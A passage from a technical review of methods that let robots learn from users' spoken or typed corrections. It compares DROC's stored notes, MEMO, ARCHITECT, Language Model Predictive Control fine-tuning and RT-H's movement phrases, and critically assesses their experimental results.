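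Another option is to let the person do all the spatial reasoning. In *CLIP-RT*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2024) had users guide an arm through whole tasks with phrases such as "move left a lot", which a language model converted into movements. They then trained an image-based policy on the recordings. They note that OLAF only refines existing skills, whereas their method can teach new ones. But someone has to describe every movement of ten demonstrations per skill, which is far more talking than OLAF's one sentence per mistake.

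*CoachSI* (2026) changes the recorded instructions instead of the robot's actions. A coach guides the policy with a series of instructions, and a program keeps only the successful attempts. CoachSI replaces the coach's instructions in those recordings with the original task instruction, then fine-tunes the policy on them together with human demonstrations. At deployment, the robot receives only the task instruction. Both CoachSI and OLAF train the guidance into the policy's weights, but CoachSI can use a coached attempt only if it completes the task, while OLAF can use one that the user stopped halfway.

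## DROC: storing corrections as written notes

DROC (Distillation and Retrieval of Online Corrections), which Zha and colleagues published in November 2023, stores a user's correction as a written note, whereas OLAF trains it into the weights of a neural network.

DROC has no imitation-learned policy to retrain, because GPT-4 writes the robot's programs. GPT-4 first splits the instruction into short skills such as "open the top drawer". It then writes a few lines of code for each skill, using ready-made functions that locate an object, move the gripper or close it. DROC takes this second step from Code as Policies, an earlier system in which a language model writes a robot's control code. To open a drawer, the program looks up where to grasp the handle, moves the gripper there, closes it and pulls back by a set distance. A correction can change the order of the skills, or a number such as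 the pull distance.

### One task, two kinds of mistake

In the paper's main example, the instruction is "put the scissors in the top drawer", and GPT-4 plans to pick up the scissors first. But the drawer is closed and the robot has only one arm, so it couldn't open the drawer while holding them. The user interrupts with "You should open the drawer first." GPT-4 makes a new plan, and the arm reaches for the drawer but misses the handle. The user then says "Move a little bit to the right", followed by "a bit more". (The paper doesn't specify whether users spoke their corrections or typed them.)

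GPT-4 first classifies each correction as plan-level or skill-level. "You should open the drawer first" is a plan-level correction because it concerns which steps the robot takes and in what order. Corrections about the user's preferences or the robot's physical limits are also plan-level. For these, GPT-4 takes the correction, the original plan and the current skill, and writes a new plan. "Move a little bit to the right" is a skill-level correction because the robot is taking the right step but doing it badly. Here GPT-4 keeps the plan and writes new code.

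To write that code, GPT-4 may need the earlier exchange as context, since "a bit more" means nothing without the movement before it. Zha and colleagues argue that including the whole exchange every time would bury the important part in a long prompt. DROC therefore uses a separate query, which gives GPT-4 the correction without the earlier exchange, to determine whether the correction depends on the last interaction, the initial interaction or neither. In the prompt's examples, "Keep going" depends on the last interaction, "Now you can continue" on the initial one, and "Move right a little bit" on neither. The program then adds only the part that GPT-4 chose. With this step, DROC should be able to handle "no, the other way", which LILAC could not.

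GPT-4 also has to decide whether a direction such as "right" is fixed or measured from the object. Zha and colleagues observed that people tend to give directions relative to the object. While the robot is opening a drawer, for instance, "move forward a bit" means towards the drawer. The program therefore gives GPT-4 some of the object's geometry, such as the direction the drawer's front faces, to use in writing the movement. When a distance is vague, GPT-4 scales the movement to the size of the object, so "a little bit" is shorter for a small object than for a large one. In OLAF, every correction produced a change of the same size.

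The speaker's own viewpoint is not one of the options, and the paper doesn't report how often GPT-4 chose the frame the user meant.

### What goes into a note

Once the robot has completed a skill or the user has accepted a new plan, GPT-4 receives the full exchange and selects what to keep. It first lists the types of knowledge that could help with similar tasks, then extracts their values from the exchange. For the drawer, these are the grasp pose (the position and angle of the gripper) and the pull distance. The note records the pose that finally worked and leaves out the user's two corrections, "move right" and "a bit more".

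Liu and colleagues' objection to storing sentences applies much less to a note like this, because a grasp pose measured from the handle remains correct if someone moves the drawer. The pose can still be wrong for a drawer with a different handle, so DROC also compares how objects look.

Plan-level notes are sentences that can describe a limit of the robot ("the robot can only grasp one thing at a time"), a condition of the task (scissors can't go in a full drawer) or a preference (milk over coke). If the user's wording was ambiguous, the note also records which object the user meant.

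The program also keeps a list of object states. After the robot opens the top drawer, the list shows it as open, but at the start every state is "N/A". Zha and colleagues considered having a VLM describe the scene, but the open-source models available at the time were too sensitive to the camera's viewpoint. So when the planner made picking up the scissors the first step, its input didn't show that the drawer was closed. Some of the plan-level corrections probably made up for this missing information, and a robot with better vision might not need them.

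DROC stores all of these notes in a dictionary keyed by task name. A person could open it, read the notes and delete a line. This is far easier than removing one user's influence from a trained network, as Pathak and Krishna tried to do.

Condensing an exchange also discards most of it. *How Should a Home Robot Update Its Memories When Human Routines Change?* (2026) examines this problem in simulated households where a resident falls ill, recovers and later falls ill again, so that objects move to new places and back. Keeping past sightings helped the robot find things, and the paper argues that researchers should test how much written memories preserve about routines that return. That robot learned from what it saw, not from corrections, but a DROC note could also lose details if GPT-4 judges them irrelevant.

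### Finding the right note

Some notes are useful for almost any task, such as the fact that the robot has one arm, and DROC can retrieve these every time. For the others, GPT-4 first picks the stored tasks that are similar in meaning to the new one. DROC then compares the object in front of the robot with the objects from those tasks and retrieves the note whose object looks most similar. It compares them using DINOv2, a pretrained vision model that turns an image into a vector. If the user describes the object's appearance, as in "the white drawer", a different model, CLIP, compares those words with the stored images.

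The visual stage matters when two tasks have nearly the same name. Suppose the robot has opened one drawer with a knob and another with a horizontal handle, and the user now asks it to open the bottom drawer, which also has a horizontal handle. Both stored tasks are about opening a drawer, so the robot needs the images to tell that the new handle looks like the earlier horizontal one and that it should reuse that grasp.

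Cups were a harder test. The robot can hang an upside-down cup on a rack directly, but it has to turn an upright cup over first. Zha and colleagues supplied DROC with notes from cups that differed in both colour and orientation, so matching by colour could have led to the wrong procedure. DROC needed fewer corrections than a version without the visual comparison. However, the program always takes the closest match, and Zha and colleagues mention no minimum similarity. Even if none of the stored drawers looks much like the new one, the robot will reuse a grasp from one of them.

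### Five skills, each repeated three times

Zha and colleagues tested skill-level corrections on a real robot arm with five tasks: opening a drawer, putting scissors in a drawer, putting tape in a drawer, hanging a cup on a rack and picking up various objects. The tape task used five tapes and two drawers, and the last task used six objects. A user corrected the robot until it completed the task. The researchers then moved the objects or swapped them for others, and the robot tried again with the notes from the previous attempt. Each task had three iterations, and the results are averages over six rounds of experiments.

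The robot needed fewer corrections from one iteration to the next, and few or none by the end. (For the cup task, the paper compares versions of the system instead of showing this decline.) The robot also needed fewer corrections to put tape in a drawer when it could use what it had learned from putting scissors in the white drawer. So the notes persisted, and they generalized at least to new positions and similar objects.

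In the first iteration, DROC also needed less than half as many corrections as Code as Policies. Code as Policies had the same prompts and functions but treated each correction as a new instruction, so it had no record of the movement that "a bit more" referred to. Zha and colleagues take the lower number of corrections as evidence that DROC responds to corrections more effectively, an ability separate from its long-term memory. But they also tested a version of DROC "with no initial history", which suggests that the full system began at least some tasks with notes from earlier work. If it did, memory may have contributed to the first-iteration result too.

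Three of the paper's authors gave all the skill-level corrections, with one person handling each task from start to finish. This kept the corrections consistent, but the authors knew how DROC scales a distance and which reference frames it considers. Someone who had never seen the system would probably need more corrections, and their less precise wording might lead to worse notes. A person was present to correct the robot in every iteration, so the results show how much help it needed and don't include an autonomous success rate.

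### Seven pairs of tasks for plans

The researchers designed seven pairs of tasks to test plan-level corrections. In each pair, a user corrected the robot on a training task, and the robot then used its notes on a test task. In one pair, the robot put scissors in a drawer and then had to clean the table. The useful note was that this user wants stationery in the white drawer. In another, it placed a book on a shelf and then had to put away a DVD, and the useful note was that the white shelf was full. In a third, the note "User doesn't drink black coffee" came from bringing a cup of coffee and applied to making one.

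The comparison system saved the plans from the training tasks and retrieved them without extracting general knowledge. The table gives the average number of corrections each system needed on the test tasks, with three trials per pair.

| Knowledge needed in the test task | DROC | Retrieving old plans |
|---|---|---|
| User preferences | 0.5 | 1 |
| What the robot or task allows | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| Common sense | 0 | 1.5 |
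| Facts about the scene | 0.5 | 1.5 |

DROC needed fewer corrections in every row. The largest difference was in common sense, where the robot applied notes such as "Same types of clothing go to same place" without further help. The general statement was more useful than an old plan for shoes because the plan contains nothing about shelves or shirts.

These numbers are small, with differences of 0.5 to 1.5 corrections per task. The rows also overlap, since the pair about setting a table required common sense, facts about the scene and knowledge of what was feasible, and so counts towards three of them. A third column for a planner with no memory would have been useful, because an old plan for a different task could mislead GPT-4. If it did, part of DROC's lead would come from a weak baseline.

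A more serious limitation is that the researchers wrote each test task so that the note from its training task would apply. This fairly tests whether GPT-4 can write a useful note and find it again, but it gives little evidence of how often notes would be useful over a month of ordinary housework. It also can't detect overgeneralization, because no test included a note that the robot should have ignored, such as "The white shelf is full" after someone has cleared the shelf.

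### A test with other people's corrections

In *From Local Corrections to Generalized Skills*, Christie, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave this kind of memory a harder test. Twenty participants, seven of whom had no robotics experience, gave a simulated arm 224 corrections on 20 tasks such as making toast and emptying a fridge. The researchers then used five other tasks, including pouring from a can and closing a bottle, to compare their own system, MEMO, with a version of DROC that had received the same corrections.

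MEMO stores a paraphrase of each correction with two labels, one for the action and one for the object. When the robot is about to start a step, the program scores each stored note by

r = (λ₁ cos(action) + λ₂ cos(object)) / (λ₁ + λ₂),

where each cosine measures how similar the note's label is in meaning to that of the new step, and the weights λ₁ and λ₂ determine how much each label counts. A note about opening a toaster can therefore score well when the robot has to open an oven, since the action is the same and the objects are related.

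MEMO also has two features that DROC lacks. When a step succeeds, a language model turns the code into a reusable template by removing the specific numbers. Between sessions, it merges notes that have the same labels, which might reduce fifty notes about doors to a handful. It also discards notes that contradict a template, since the template's code has already worked.

In simulation, with no corrections on the new tasks, MEMO succeeded 78% of the time. The result for the DROC version is unclear, because the paper's text gives 28% for it and 40% for a system without any memory, while a figure caption gives 40% for the DROC version. Another caption puts success with an empty memory at about 30%, so the two numbers are probably swapped in the text. If so, storing 224 corrections as separate notes raised success on new tasks from 28% to 40%, a much weaker effect than DROC's original experiments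 might suggest. If the text is right, the notes lowered success from 40% to 28%.

One reason is that the program sometimes retrieved irrelevant notes. On the can-pouring task, MEMO succeeded every time with merged notes but only 40% of the time with unmerged notes. Zha and colleagues would have encountered this problem less, because their robot had a small number of notes from a few users.

Christie and colleagues then used the notes from simulation to test the same five tasks on a real arm, with five attempts per task and up to five corrections per attempt. MEMO succeeded in 88% of attempts and needed 1.52 corrections on average, compared with 60% and 2.76 for the DROC version. With unmerged notes, MEMO succeeded in 84% of attempts but needed 2.2 corrections. Most of its higher success rate on the real arm therefore seems to come from the other additions, especially the templates, which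 record what the robot did right. The researchers built the DROC version themselves and describe it as MEMO without its new parts, so the original DROC, which has visual retrieval, might have done better.

### Loading every note

ARCHITECT, the system in *A Few Words Go a Long Way*, avoids choosing the wrong note by loading all of them. A language model rewrites each correction as a short "skill", and the program includes every skill in the prompt before it generates new code.

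One of these skills began when a user told the robot to keep lowering a pasta box until it touched the shelf. From this, the language model wrote a full procedure for placing an object on "a surface (shelf, table, tray, etc.)". The arm moves down by up to 25 cm, stops when it detects a force of 5 newtons, and only then opens the gripper. The model added the force threshold and the other surfaces, neither of which the user had mentioned, and so determined how widely the correction applies. The broader scope is sensible here, because the robot shouldn't drop a box onto a table either.

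Six participants each corrected the robot as it placed a cup upright on a table, and then had it place a pasta box upright on a shelf. With an empty library, they gave an average of 4.67 corrections per trial. With the skills from their earlier session, they averaged 0.83, and three of the six gave none. The study also measured success without corrections, which DROC's experiments did not. The robot completed the second task for four of the six participants with the earlier skills, and for none with an empty library.

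Both failures came from participants who had given only one correction on the cup. The robot's grasps varied between attempts, so a grasp could succeed by luck. The participant then had no reason to comment, and the library contained nothing about grasping when the next attempt went wrong. As with DROC, the researchers chose the second task because it was likely to produce the same kinds of mistake as the first. Loading the whole library also becomes harder as it grows. Christie and colleagues chose retrieval because language models perform worse with longer inputs.

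### Spoken teaching and household preferences

*Vocal Sandbox* (Grannen, Karamcheti and colleagues, 2024) stores what users teach as named functions. If someone says "now can you pack the candy in the bag" and the robot has no function for packing, it asks them to explain. They answer, "Pick up the candy; go above the bag; drop it." A language model turns this into a general function for packing any object, which the user can then refer to by name. Users held a button and spoke, and speech recognition transcribed their words. The DROC paper is less clear about how its users gave input.

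Eight people without relevant expertise assembled gift bags with the robot. They spent 22.1% less time supervising it than with the comparison systems, and the robot made 67.1% fewer errors in carrying out skills. Part of the drop in errors came from letting users click on an object in the camera image to show the robot where it was. The version that accepted only spoken teaching made significantly more errors. This fits the authors' view that language alone is not enough to teach a robot to recognize new objects or make complex movements.

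It's also unclear how long the functions last. In *ProVox*, a follow-up to Vocal Sandbox, a new function is available "for the remainder of the interaction" (Grannen, Karamcheti and colleagues, 2025). The study covered four gift bags, so it provides evidence that functions persist within a session, but not that they persist from one day to the next.

A household robot would need to remember some requests for months and forget others by the evening. *CarryOn* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instructs the planner to save lasting preferences, such as a vegetarian diet, in a user profile and to leave temporary requests in the current conversation. If the user changes or withdraws a preference, the system replaces or deletes the entry. DROC can update the state of an object, but its paper describes no comparable way for a user to withdraw a preference. CarryOn also uses a program to analyse the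 robot's failed attempts. In tests, this program raised the success rate for recovering from dropped objects and similar failures from 13% to 80%, without corrections from users.

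## Language Model Predictive Control: learning from past teaching sessions

In *Learning to Learn Faster from Human Feedback with Language Model Predictive Control*, Liang, Xia and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind recorded people teaching robots through a typed chat and fine-tuned the language model on the recordings. They wanted later users to need fewer corrections, even on tasks that nobody had taught before. DROC, by contrast, stores a user's correction as a note and leaves the language model unchanged.

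This makes the robot easier to correct, but it doesn't give the robot a memory of any particular correction. If a user tells a robot dog on Monday to lift its paw higher, the system has no record of that correction to look up on Tuesday. At most, the user's session is one of several hundred that slightly changed the model's weights.

### From a typed message to a movement

The user types into a chat window next to a simulation of the robot. PaLM 2-S, a Google language model, answers with reward code, a short program that scores how well the robot is doing. If the task is to lift an apple, the code might reward the robot for keeping its gripper close to the apple and for raising it 25 cm. A motion planner then searches for the movements that maximise the score.

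The model's input contains a description of the robot, the functions it can use, one or two example sessions and the current chat. Corrections work within a session because the chat stays in the input. When the user types "a bit more to the left", the model has the program that first moved the object left and an instruction to rewrite the whole program with the change. After the session, the chat is cleared and the next user starts from the same prompt.

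The prompts also define the reference frame for directions. For a mobile robot with one arm, "left" means the robot's left. For a pair of Kuka industrial arms, the researchers added arrows and the words "left" and "right" to the simulated scene. Such labels could have helped LILAC's users, but real kitchens don't have them.

Thirty-five people who were neither researchers nor engineers taught 78 tasks to five types of robot: a robot dog, a mobile robot, two types of two-armed robot, and an arm with a three-fingered hand. They had up to seven rounds to get each task right and decided for themselves whether the robot had succeeded.

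### A session in three turns

The following session is invented, but its numbers come from a figure in an earlier version of the paper by Liang and colleagues. A user wants the robot dog to sit and give a high five.

1. The user types "Sit and give me a high five." The model's code lowers the torso to 0.2 m and tilts it by 45 degrees, but in the wrong direction, so the dog's nose points at the floor.
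2. The user types "No, the other way." The first program is still in the input, so the model can reverse the tilt, and the dog sits.
3. The user types "Now lift your front left paw." The model keeps the code for sitting and adds a line that raises the paw to 0.3 m. The user clicks the success button.

The system saves the session as a sequence,

[P, h₀, c₀, h₁, c₁, h₂, c₂, r],

where P is the prompt, each h is a message from the user, each c is the code that the model wrote in reply, and r is the user's verdict.

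### Learning to predict the user

For fine-tuning, the model receives P and h₀ and has to produce the rest of the session. Training increases the probability

p(c₀, h₁, c₁, h₂, c₂, r | P, h₀),

which covers the user's later messages as well as the code. A model that has learned this well should expect a nose-down dog to be followed by something like "No, the other way." Liang and colleagues compare it to the models that roboticists use to predict how the world will respond to an action. Here the action is a program, and the response is what the user types next.

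The researchers trained the model on 299 successful sessions, after another language model had reworded each user message in five ways. Including failed sessions lowered the success rate on unseen tasks by 14.0 percentage points. The researchers weren't sure why, but suggested that a model trained on both kinds of session would predict fewer successful ones, leaving the system less to choose from.

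The system uses the model's predictions to choose its reply. After each user message, the model generates eight continuations of the session. Because the model was trained only on successful sessions, the system treats any continuation that ends within the length limit as a predicted success. It picks the one with the fewest turns and runs only the first program in it. If no continuation ends within the limit, it picks one at random. The user's actual reply then replaces the predicted one, and the model generates eight new continuations.

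In the high-five example, one predicted continuation might start with the wrong tilt and need three turns. Another might start with a correct sitting position but need a second turn to raise the paw. If a third raises the paw immediately and succeeds after one turn, the system runs the program from the third.

Model predictive control means predicting the results of several courses of action, taking the first step of the best one, and then planning again. The motion planner already plans movements this way, and Language Model Predictive Control (LMPC) applies the same method to conversations.

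The predictions may be unreliable because the model reads only text. If the dog falls over, the model has to infer this from the code or the user's complaint. The shortest continuation could also be the most optimistic one. Liang and colleagues did not test a version that trains on whole sessions but writes a single continuation, so their results don't show how much the search contributes. When a reviewer raised a similar point, they agreed that separating the effects of the training and the search would be useful, but left this for future work.

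They tested a simpler variant, LMPC-Skip, which trains the model to go straight to the final, successful program. In the example, the model would learn to produce c₂ from h₀, without the two corrections in between. They call the full method LMPC-Rollouts.

### The "top-user" label

Some users taught the robots better than others. To identify the better teachers, Liang and colleagues averaged each user's success rates over the tasks they had taught, weighting each task by how often users failed at it overall. Success at a task with an 80% failure rate counted four times as much as success at one with a 20% failure rate.

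During training, each session carried its user's ID, except that roughly the top quarter of users shared the ID "top-user". After training, the system put "top-user" in the prompt for everyone, so the model predicted each session as if a good teacher were typing.

Ten people qualified. Their sessions covered only 11 training tasks and made up about 11% of the training data, but labeling them had a large effect. On the two robots used for this test, training on everyone's sessions without the label reduced success on unseen tasks by 10.5 points for LMPC-Rollouts and 26.1 for LMPC-Skip. Training only on the top users' sessions reduced it by 21.7 and 13.6 points, respectively. The model apparently needed both the variety of the other users' sessions and a way to tell which sessions to imitate.

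A reviewer worried that the top-user label would favour people who already wrote in a way the model understood. There is some evidence of this, since LMPC-Rollouts raised the success rate on unseen tasks by 26.3 points for top users, though other users also gained 18.9 points. It is less clear what made the top users good. GPT-4 rated their messages as kinder and less numerical than other people's, but Liang and colleagues describe this analysis as preliminary. Top users may have been kinder because the robot was doing what they wanted.

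The user IDs could also have helped the model learn what each person means by a phrase like "a bit to the left", which may be 2 cm to one person and 10 cm to another. But because the system treated everyone as "top-user", the experiments didn't test whether it could adapt to individuals.

### What the improvements measure

Liang and colleagues define teachability as the average number of messages a user types before the robot succeeds, including the first instruction. A score of 1 means that the robot needed no corrections. The published averages include only successful sessions, so a robot that completed easy tasks on the first instruction and failed at everything else would still score 1.

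The researchers therefore also report success rates. They kept 27 of the 78 tasks out of training, and users didn't know which version of the model they were talking to. The "retrieval" row is for the unmodified model with similar past examples added to its input.

| Model | Success, training tasks | Success, unseen tasks | Unseen tasks: success on first message | Unseen tasks: success after corrections | Unseen tasks: messages per successful session |
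|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-S | 34.8% | 39.4% | 17.5% | 21.9% | 2.4 |
| Retrieval | 46.4% | 51.9% | 27.9% | 24.0% | 2.0 |
| LMPC-Skip | 56.0% | 59.4% | 41.7% | 17.8% | 1.6 |
| LMPC-Rollouts | 51.9% | 66.3% | 34.8% | 31.5% | 1.9 |

According to the abstract, LMPC improved success on unseen tasks "by 26.9%". This is an increase of 26.9 percentage points, from 39.4% to 66.3%, or about 68% in relative terms. In the abstract, the number of corrections also falls from 2.4 to 1.9, but these figures include the first instruction, so the number of actual corrections in a successful session fell from about 1.4 to 0.9.

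Most of the improvement, 17.3 of the 26.9 points, came from sessions in which the first program was already right and needed no correction. The model also became easier to correct. When the first attempt at an unseen task failed, users of the original model later succeeded about 27% of the time (21.9 out of the remaining 82.5). With LMPC-Rollouts they succeeded about 48% of the time, compared with 31% for LMPC-Skip. Learning the whole conversation seems to help with corrections more than learning only its final program. Liang and colleagues suggest using LMPC-Skip for the first reply and LMPC-Rollouts after that, which seems sensible, although they didn't test the combination.

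The improved model still often failed to act on feedback. On unseen tasks, users rated only 26.5% of its replies to their feedback as good, up from 18.1%.

Each model had about four sessions on a typical task and roughly a hundred across the unseen tasks. A 27-point gain is unlikely to be luck, but the 7-point difference between the two versions of LMPC could be. Practice doesn't seem to explain the gain either, since users did no better with the original model in the second half of the study than in the first.

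Many of the unseen tasks were also close to the training tasks, so the results show real but fairly limited generalization. The robot dog trained on a high five with its right paw and was tested on one with its left. Another task changed from closing the middle drawer in training to closing the bottom one in testing.

In a separate experiment, Liang and colleagues trained on sessions from three robot types and tested on the other two, whose prompts describe different bodies and functions. LMPC-Rollouts raised success by 31.5 percentage points over the original model, and LMPC-Skip by 18.6. The models probably became better in general at writing reward code and revising it after a complaint, since the training data included no sessions with either of the test robots.

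On real hardware, average success over eight tasks rose from 53.8% to 75%, with four or five attempts per task, but the whole increase came from hopping, trotting and pushing a can. Successful sessions averaged 2.9 messages with both models.

### Easier to correct, without remembering

These experiments provide some evidence that corrections persist. On the training tasks, the original model succeeded on the first message 13.0% of the time, LMPC-Rollouts 23.5% and LMPC-Skip 34.6%. Users did not have to repeat earlier corrections to get this improvement.

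However, LMPC-Rollouts' first attempts improved even more on the unseen tasks, from 17.5% to 34.8%. If the model had mainly memorised what users said about particular tasks, it would probably have improved more on the tasks it saw in training. The unseen tasks were a little easier, which complicates the comparison, but the model seems to have learned general habits from the sessions more than individual corrections.

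Someone who has told their home robot three times that the good glasses go on the top shelf wants it to remember that. But LMPC might instead make the robot understand the fourth explanation faster. LMPC could also miss the correction entirely, because its training data leaves out sessions that ended in failure.

Liang and colleagues imagined a cycle in which people teach the robot by day and the model trains on those sessions by night. When they tried a second round of training, using sessions recorded with the improved models, success on unseen tasks fell slightly, by 1.9 points for LMPC-Rollouts and 4.7 for LMPC-Skip. They suggest that the new sessions were too similar to the old ones to teach the model anything. The first round of training helped, but the paper gives no evidence yet that further rounds add to the improvement.

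Later work on language models without robots supports predicting the teacher. Klissarov, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems while a second model, which could see the solution, gave it hints. The trained model then made better use of hints in other subjects, and its success on language puzzles rose from 42% to 56%. When they also trained a model to predict the hints, it learned to correct itself without a teacher. But the teachers were models rather than people, and Klissarov and colleagues say they have not solved how to turn what a model picks up in a conversation into lasting knowledge.

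### The dispute with retrieval

Liang and colleagues present fine-tuning as an alternative to systems such as DROC. They argue that a model tends to generalize from examples in its input by similarity, so retrieved notes help with tasks like the stored ones but much less with new ones. They say training is more likely to produce general rules.

Their retrieval baseline takes the user's first instruction, finds five similar instructions that people gave to the same robot, and adds them to the input along with the programs that eventually worked. Its success rate on unseen tasks was 51.9%, compared with 66.3% for LMPC-Rollouts. This is evidence for fine-tuning, but it only weakly supports the explanation, because retrieval improved on the original model about as much on unseen tasks (12.5 points) as on training tasks (11.6 points).

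The paper also points out that with retrieval, users succeeded at least once on 75.0% of the unseen tasks, down from 81.5% with the original model. The difference is about two tasks, and each task had only a few sessions.

The baseline is also quite unlike DROC. It stores no corrections or notes about why a program worked, and it searches only once, using the first instruction. It lacks the top-user label too. Without that label, LMPC-Rollouts scored 10.5 points lower on two of the robots, and a similar drop on all five would remove most of the 14.4-point gap. Retrieving examples only from the best teachers might have been a fairer test.

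Research on text tasks has also weakened the theoretical argument. *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights* (2022) tested small models trained on artificial data and found the pattern Liang and colleagues describe. But learning from the input was much more rule-based in models trained on ordinary language, as PaLM 2 was, especially in larger models.

In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 1.5 Flash made-up facts, such as descriptions of fictional celebrities, either in its input or through fine-tuning. They then asked it questions that required reversing or combining the facts. With the facts in its input, the model reversed the celebrity descriptions almost perfectly, while after ordinary fine-tuning it almost always failed. Fine-tuning did as well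 when the researchers had a model write rewordings of the facts and inferences from them, and added these to the training data. LMPC-Rollouts did 7.0 points worse on unseen tasks without Liang and colleagues' rewordings, which may have helped for a similar reason.

Retrieval can also help robots with tasks they have never trained on, if someone adds a suitable example. *Retrieve, Don't Retrain* (2026) took a policy trained only to open a cabinet and gave it recordings of human hands doing two other tasks. Without further training, its success rate rose from 10% to 80% at placing a bottle and from 0% to 30% at closing the cabinet, over ten attempts each. The recordings demonstrated the new tasks themselves, so this is easier than generalizing from corrections on old tasks.

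Retrieval has practical advantages that success rates don't capture. It needs no training run or access to the model's weights, and a note can be useful a minute after the user has spoken, whereas LMPC first needed hundreds of successful sessions. A wrong note is also easy to find and delete, as with DROC, but a bad behavior that LMPC has learned from past sessions is not.

The two methods are compatible, since a fine-tuned model can still use notes in its input. Retrieval could supply the fact about the glasses, and training could make the model better at acting on it. Liang and colleagues only compared the methods against each other, so their experiments don't show whether the gains would add up.

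## RT-H: correcting short descriptions of movement

LMPC needed hundreds of teaching sessions, and its language model received no images of the scene. In *RT-H*, Belkhale, Ding and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a camera-based model on 30 corrected attempts at each of eight tasks, then tested it without corrections. The corrections were short descriptions of movement, such as "move arm forward" or "rotate arm right".

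RT-H (Robot Transformer with Action Hierarchies) comes from Google DeepMind and Stanford. It builds on RT-2, an earlier Google VLA that goes from instruction to action with no intermediate step in words. Belkhale and colleagues thought this made it hard for tasks to share training data. "Pour a cup" and "pick up a coke can" have little in common as sentences, but the arm makes the same movements in both until it is holding the object. If the model has to describe the movement in words before it outputs an action, recordings of one task can help it learn the other.

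### Two queries at every step

One VLM with 55 billion weights acts as both the high-level and the low-level policy. If the task is to close a jar of pistachios, the program first prompts the model for the skill the robot should use, and the model outputs a phrase such as "move arm forward". The program then prompts the model with both the task and that phrase, and the model outputs a string of numbers that set how far the gripper moves and turns, and whether it opens or closes.

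Belkhale and colleagues write the two steps as

π(a, z | o, g) = πₕ(z | o, g) πₗ(a | o, g, z),

where o is the camera image, g is the task in words, z is the phrase and a is the action. The high-level policy πₕ gives the probability of each phrase for this image and task, and the low-level policy πₗ gives the probability of each action once the phrase is known. If "move arm forward" has a probability of 0.6, and a particular action has a probability of 0.5 given that phrase, the two together have a probability of 0.3. When a person corrects the robot, they supply z themselves, so πₕ drops out and only πₗ matters.

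Running two queries in a row would double the delay, so the model predicts each phrase one step ahead. The program can then query for the next phrase and the current action at the same time.

### Phrases written by a program

Training required a phrase describing the robot's movement at every moment of 100,000 recorded demonstrations. People were unreliable at writing these phrases. They worded the same movement in different ways, mislabelled the transitions between movements, and misjudged directions because of the camera angle.

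Belkhale and colleagues wrote a program to label the movement at each step of a recording. It reads nine numbers: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for its rotation, two for the robot's moving base and one for opening or closing the gripper. It ignores the small ones and names the rest, starting with the largest. If the arm is mostly moving forward while the gripper starts to close, the label is "move arm forward and close gripper". Combining a few basic movements produces more than 2,500 phrases, although only about 256 were in active use.

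The program also fixes the reference frame by measuring directions along the robot's own axes. The interface can display the phrase the model just predicted, which should help users learn this convention.

The wording of the labels matters too. Replacing each phrase with an arbitrary number sharply reduced success, even though the numbers marked the same movements. The model can treat "move arm forward" and "move arm forward and left" as related because they share most of their words, whereas arbitrary numbers don't show which movements are similar.

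### The same words in different scenes

Suppose the gripper is approaching the jar too low and is about to hit it. The user presses a key to enter correction mode, then types "move arm up" or presses a hotkey for it. The program puts this phrase into the second query in place of the model's own. At regular intervals, it prompts the user to keep the phrase, change it or return control to the model. Belkhale and colleagues say a microphone would also work in place of the keyboard.

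The second query still includes the image and the task, so the same phrase can produce different movements. Given "move arm left", the robot moved an oatmeal packet precisely above a bowl in one task and fitted a lid onto a jar in another. Given "move arm forward", it tilted its arm slightly to grasp a napkin, but turned its gripper to avoid a cereal dispenser. LILAC ignored the scene for such phrases and let the user set the distance with a joystick, whereas RT-H has to work out the distance from the image.

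The recordings the model learns from contain a lot of variation, even among movements with the same label. In steps labelled "move arm left", the average leftward movement was 8.2 in the paper's units, with a standard deviation of 6.3. Belkhale and colleagues take this as evidence that the meaning of a phrase depends on the scene and task, though some of the spread could come from people driving the arm at different speeds.

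A model that adapts a phrase to the scene may also give the scene too much weight. In *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control*, Chen, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained a VLA on several kinds of command, including movement phrases. When they told it to "move left", the arm moved left towards an object instead of just moving left. They see this as an advantage, and it often will be, but not when a user wants to keep the gripper clear of everything on the table.

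Zhai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Atomic Motion Coordinate for Language-Steerable and Force-Responsive Manipulation*, measured how much the text of a command affects the movement a model predicts. They fine-tuned π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, and changed only its text input while keeping the images and the arm's position fixed. For commands with a single direction, the predicted movement went the right way 50.5% of the time. But the text clearly shifted the movement in the requested direction, compared with the model's prediction from no text, in only 18.3% of cases, which means that much of the apparent response to the commands came from the scene.

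RT-H may do better, since it trained on a movement phrase for every step. Belkhale and colleagues show it following phrases that don't suit the task, such as moving away from a jar it is supposed to close. But these are selected examples, and the paper has no comparison in which the words are removed.

### Retraining only the choice of phrase

RT-H learns only from corrected attempts that ended in success, using the phrases the user entered and the images that went with them. In the jar example, the image of the low gripper becomes a training example for the first query, with "move arm up" as the right answer. The second query gets no new data, because the robot already moved up correctly when told to. YAY Robot also retrains only the part that chooses the commands, but with free-form sentences.

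The original demonstrations outnumber the corrections by about 300 to 1, so training shows the model each correction about 50 times as often as a demonstration. Corrections still make up only 4% of the training samples, while 46% come from the demonstrations and 50% are general image and text data. This mixture protects the robot's existing skills, since both queries use the same weights and training one can affect the other.

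Belkhale and colleagues also tried training the second query on the actions from the corrected attempts. This worked less well, apparently because the robot had produced those actions itself and some were poor. For example, the robot had made very small movements after grasping the jar lid during the corrections, and the retrained policy learned to hardly move. OLAF's self-imitation baseline, which learned from the robot's unedited mistakes, had a similar weakness.

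### Results on eight kitchen tasks

The eight tasks were among the hardest in the training data and included opening and closing the pistachio jar, putting a bowl under a cereal dispenser and pulling a napkin from its holder. Belkhale and colleagues ran 80 trials per policy, ten of each task. The table gives average success rates across the tasks, with nobody correcting the robot during the test.

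| Policy and training data | Before learning from corrections | After | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-H, phrases only | 40% | 63% | +23 |
| RT-H, phrases and actions | 40% | 49% | +9 |
| RT-2, physical takeovers | 25% | 13% | −12 |

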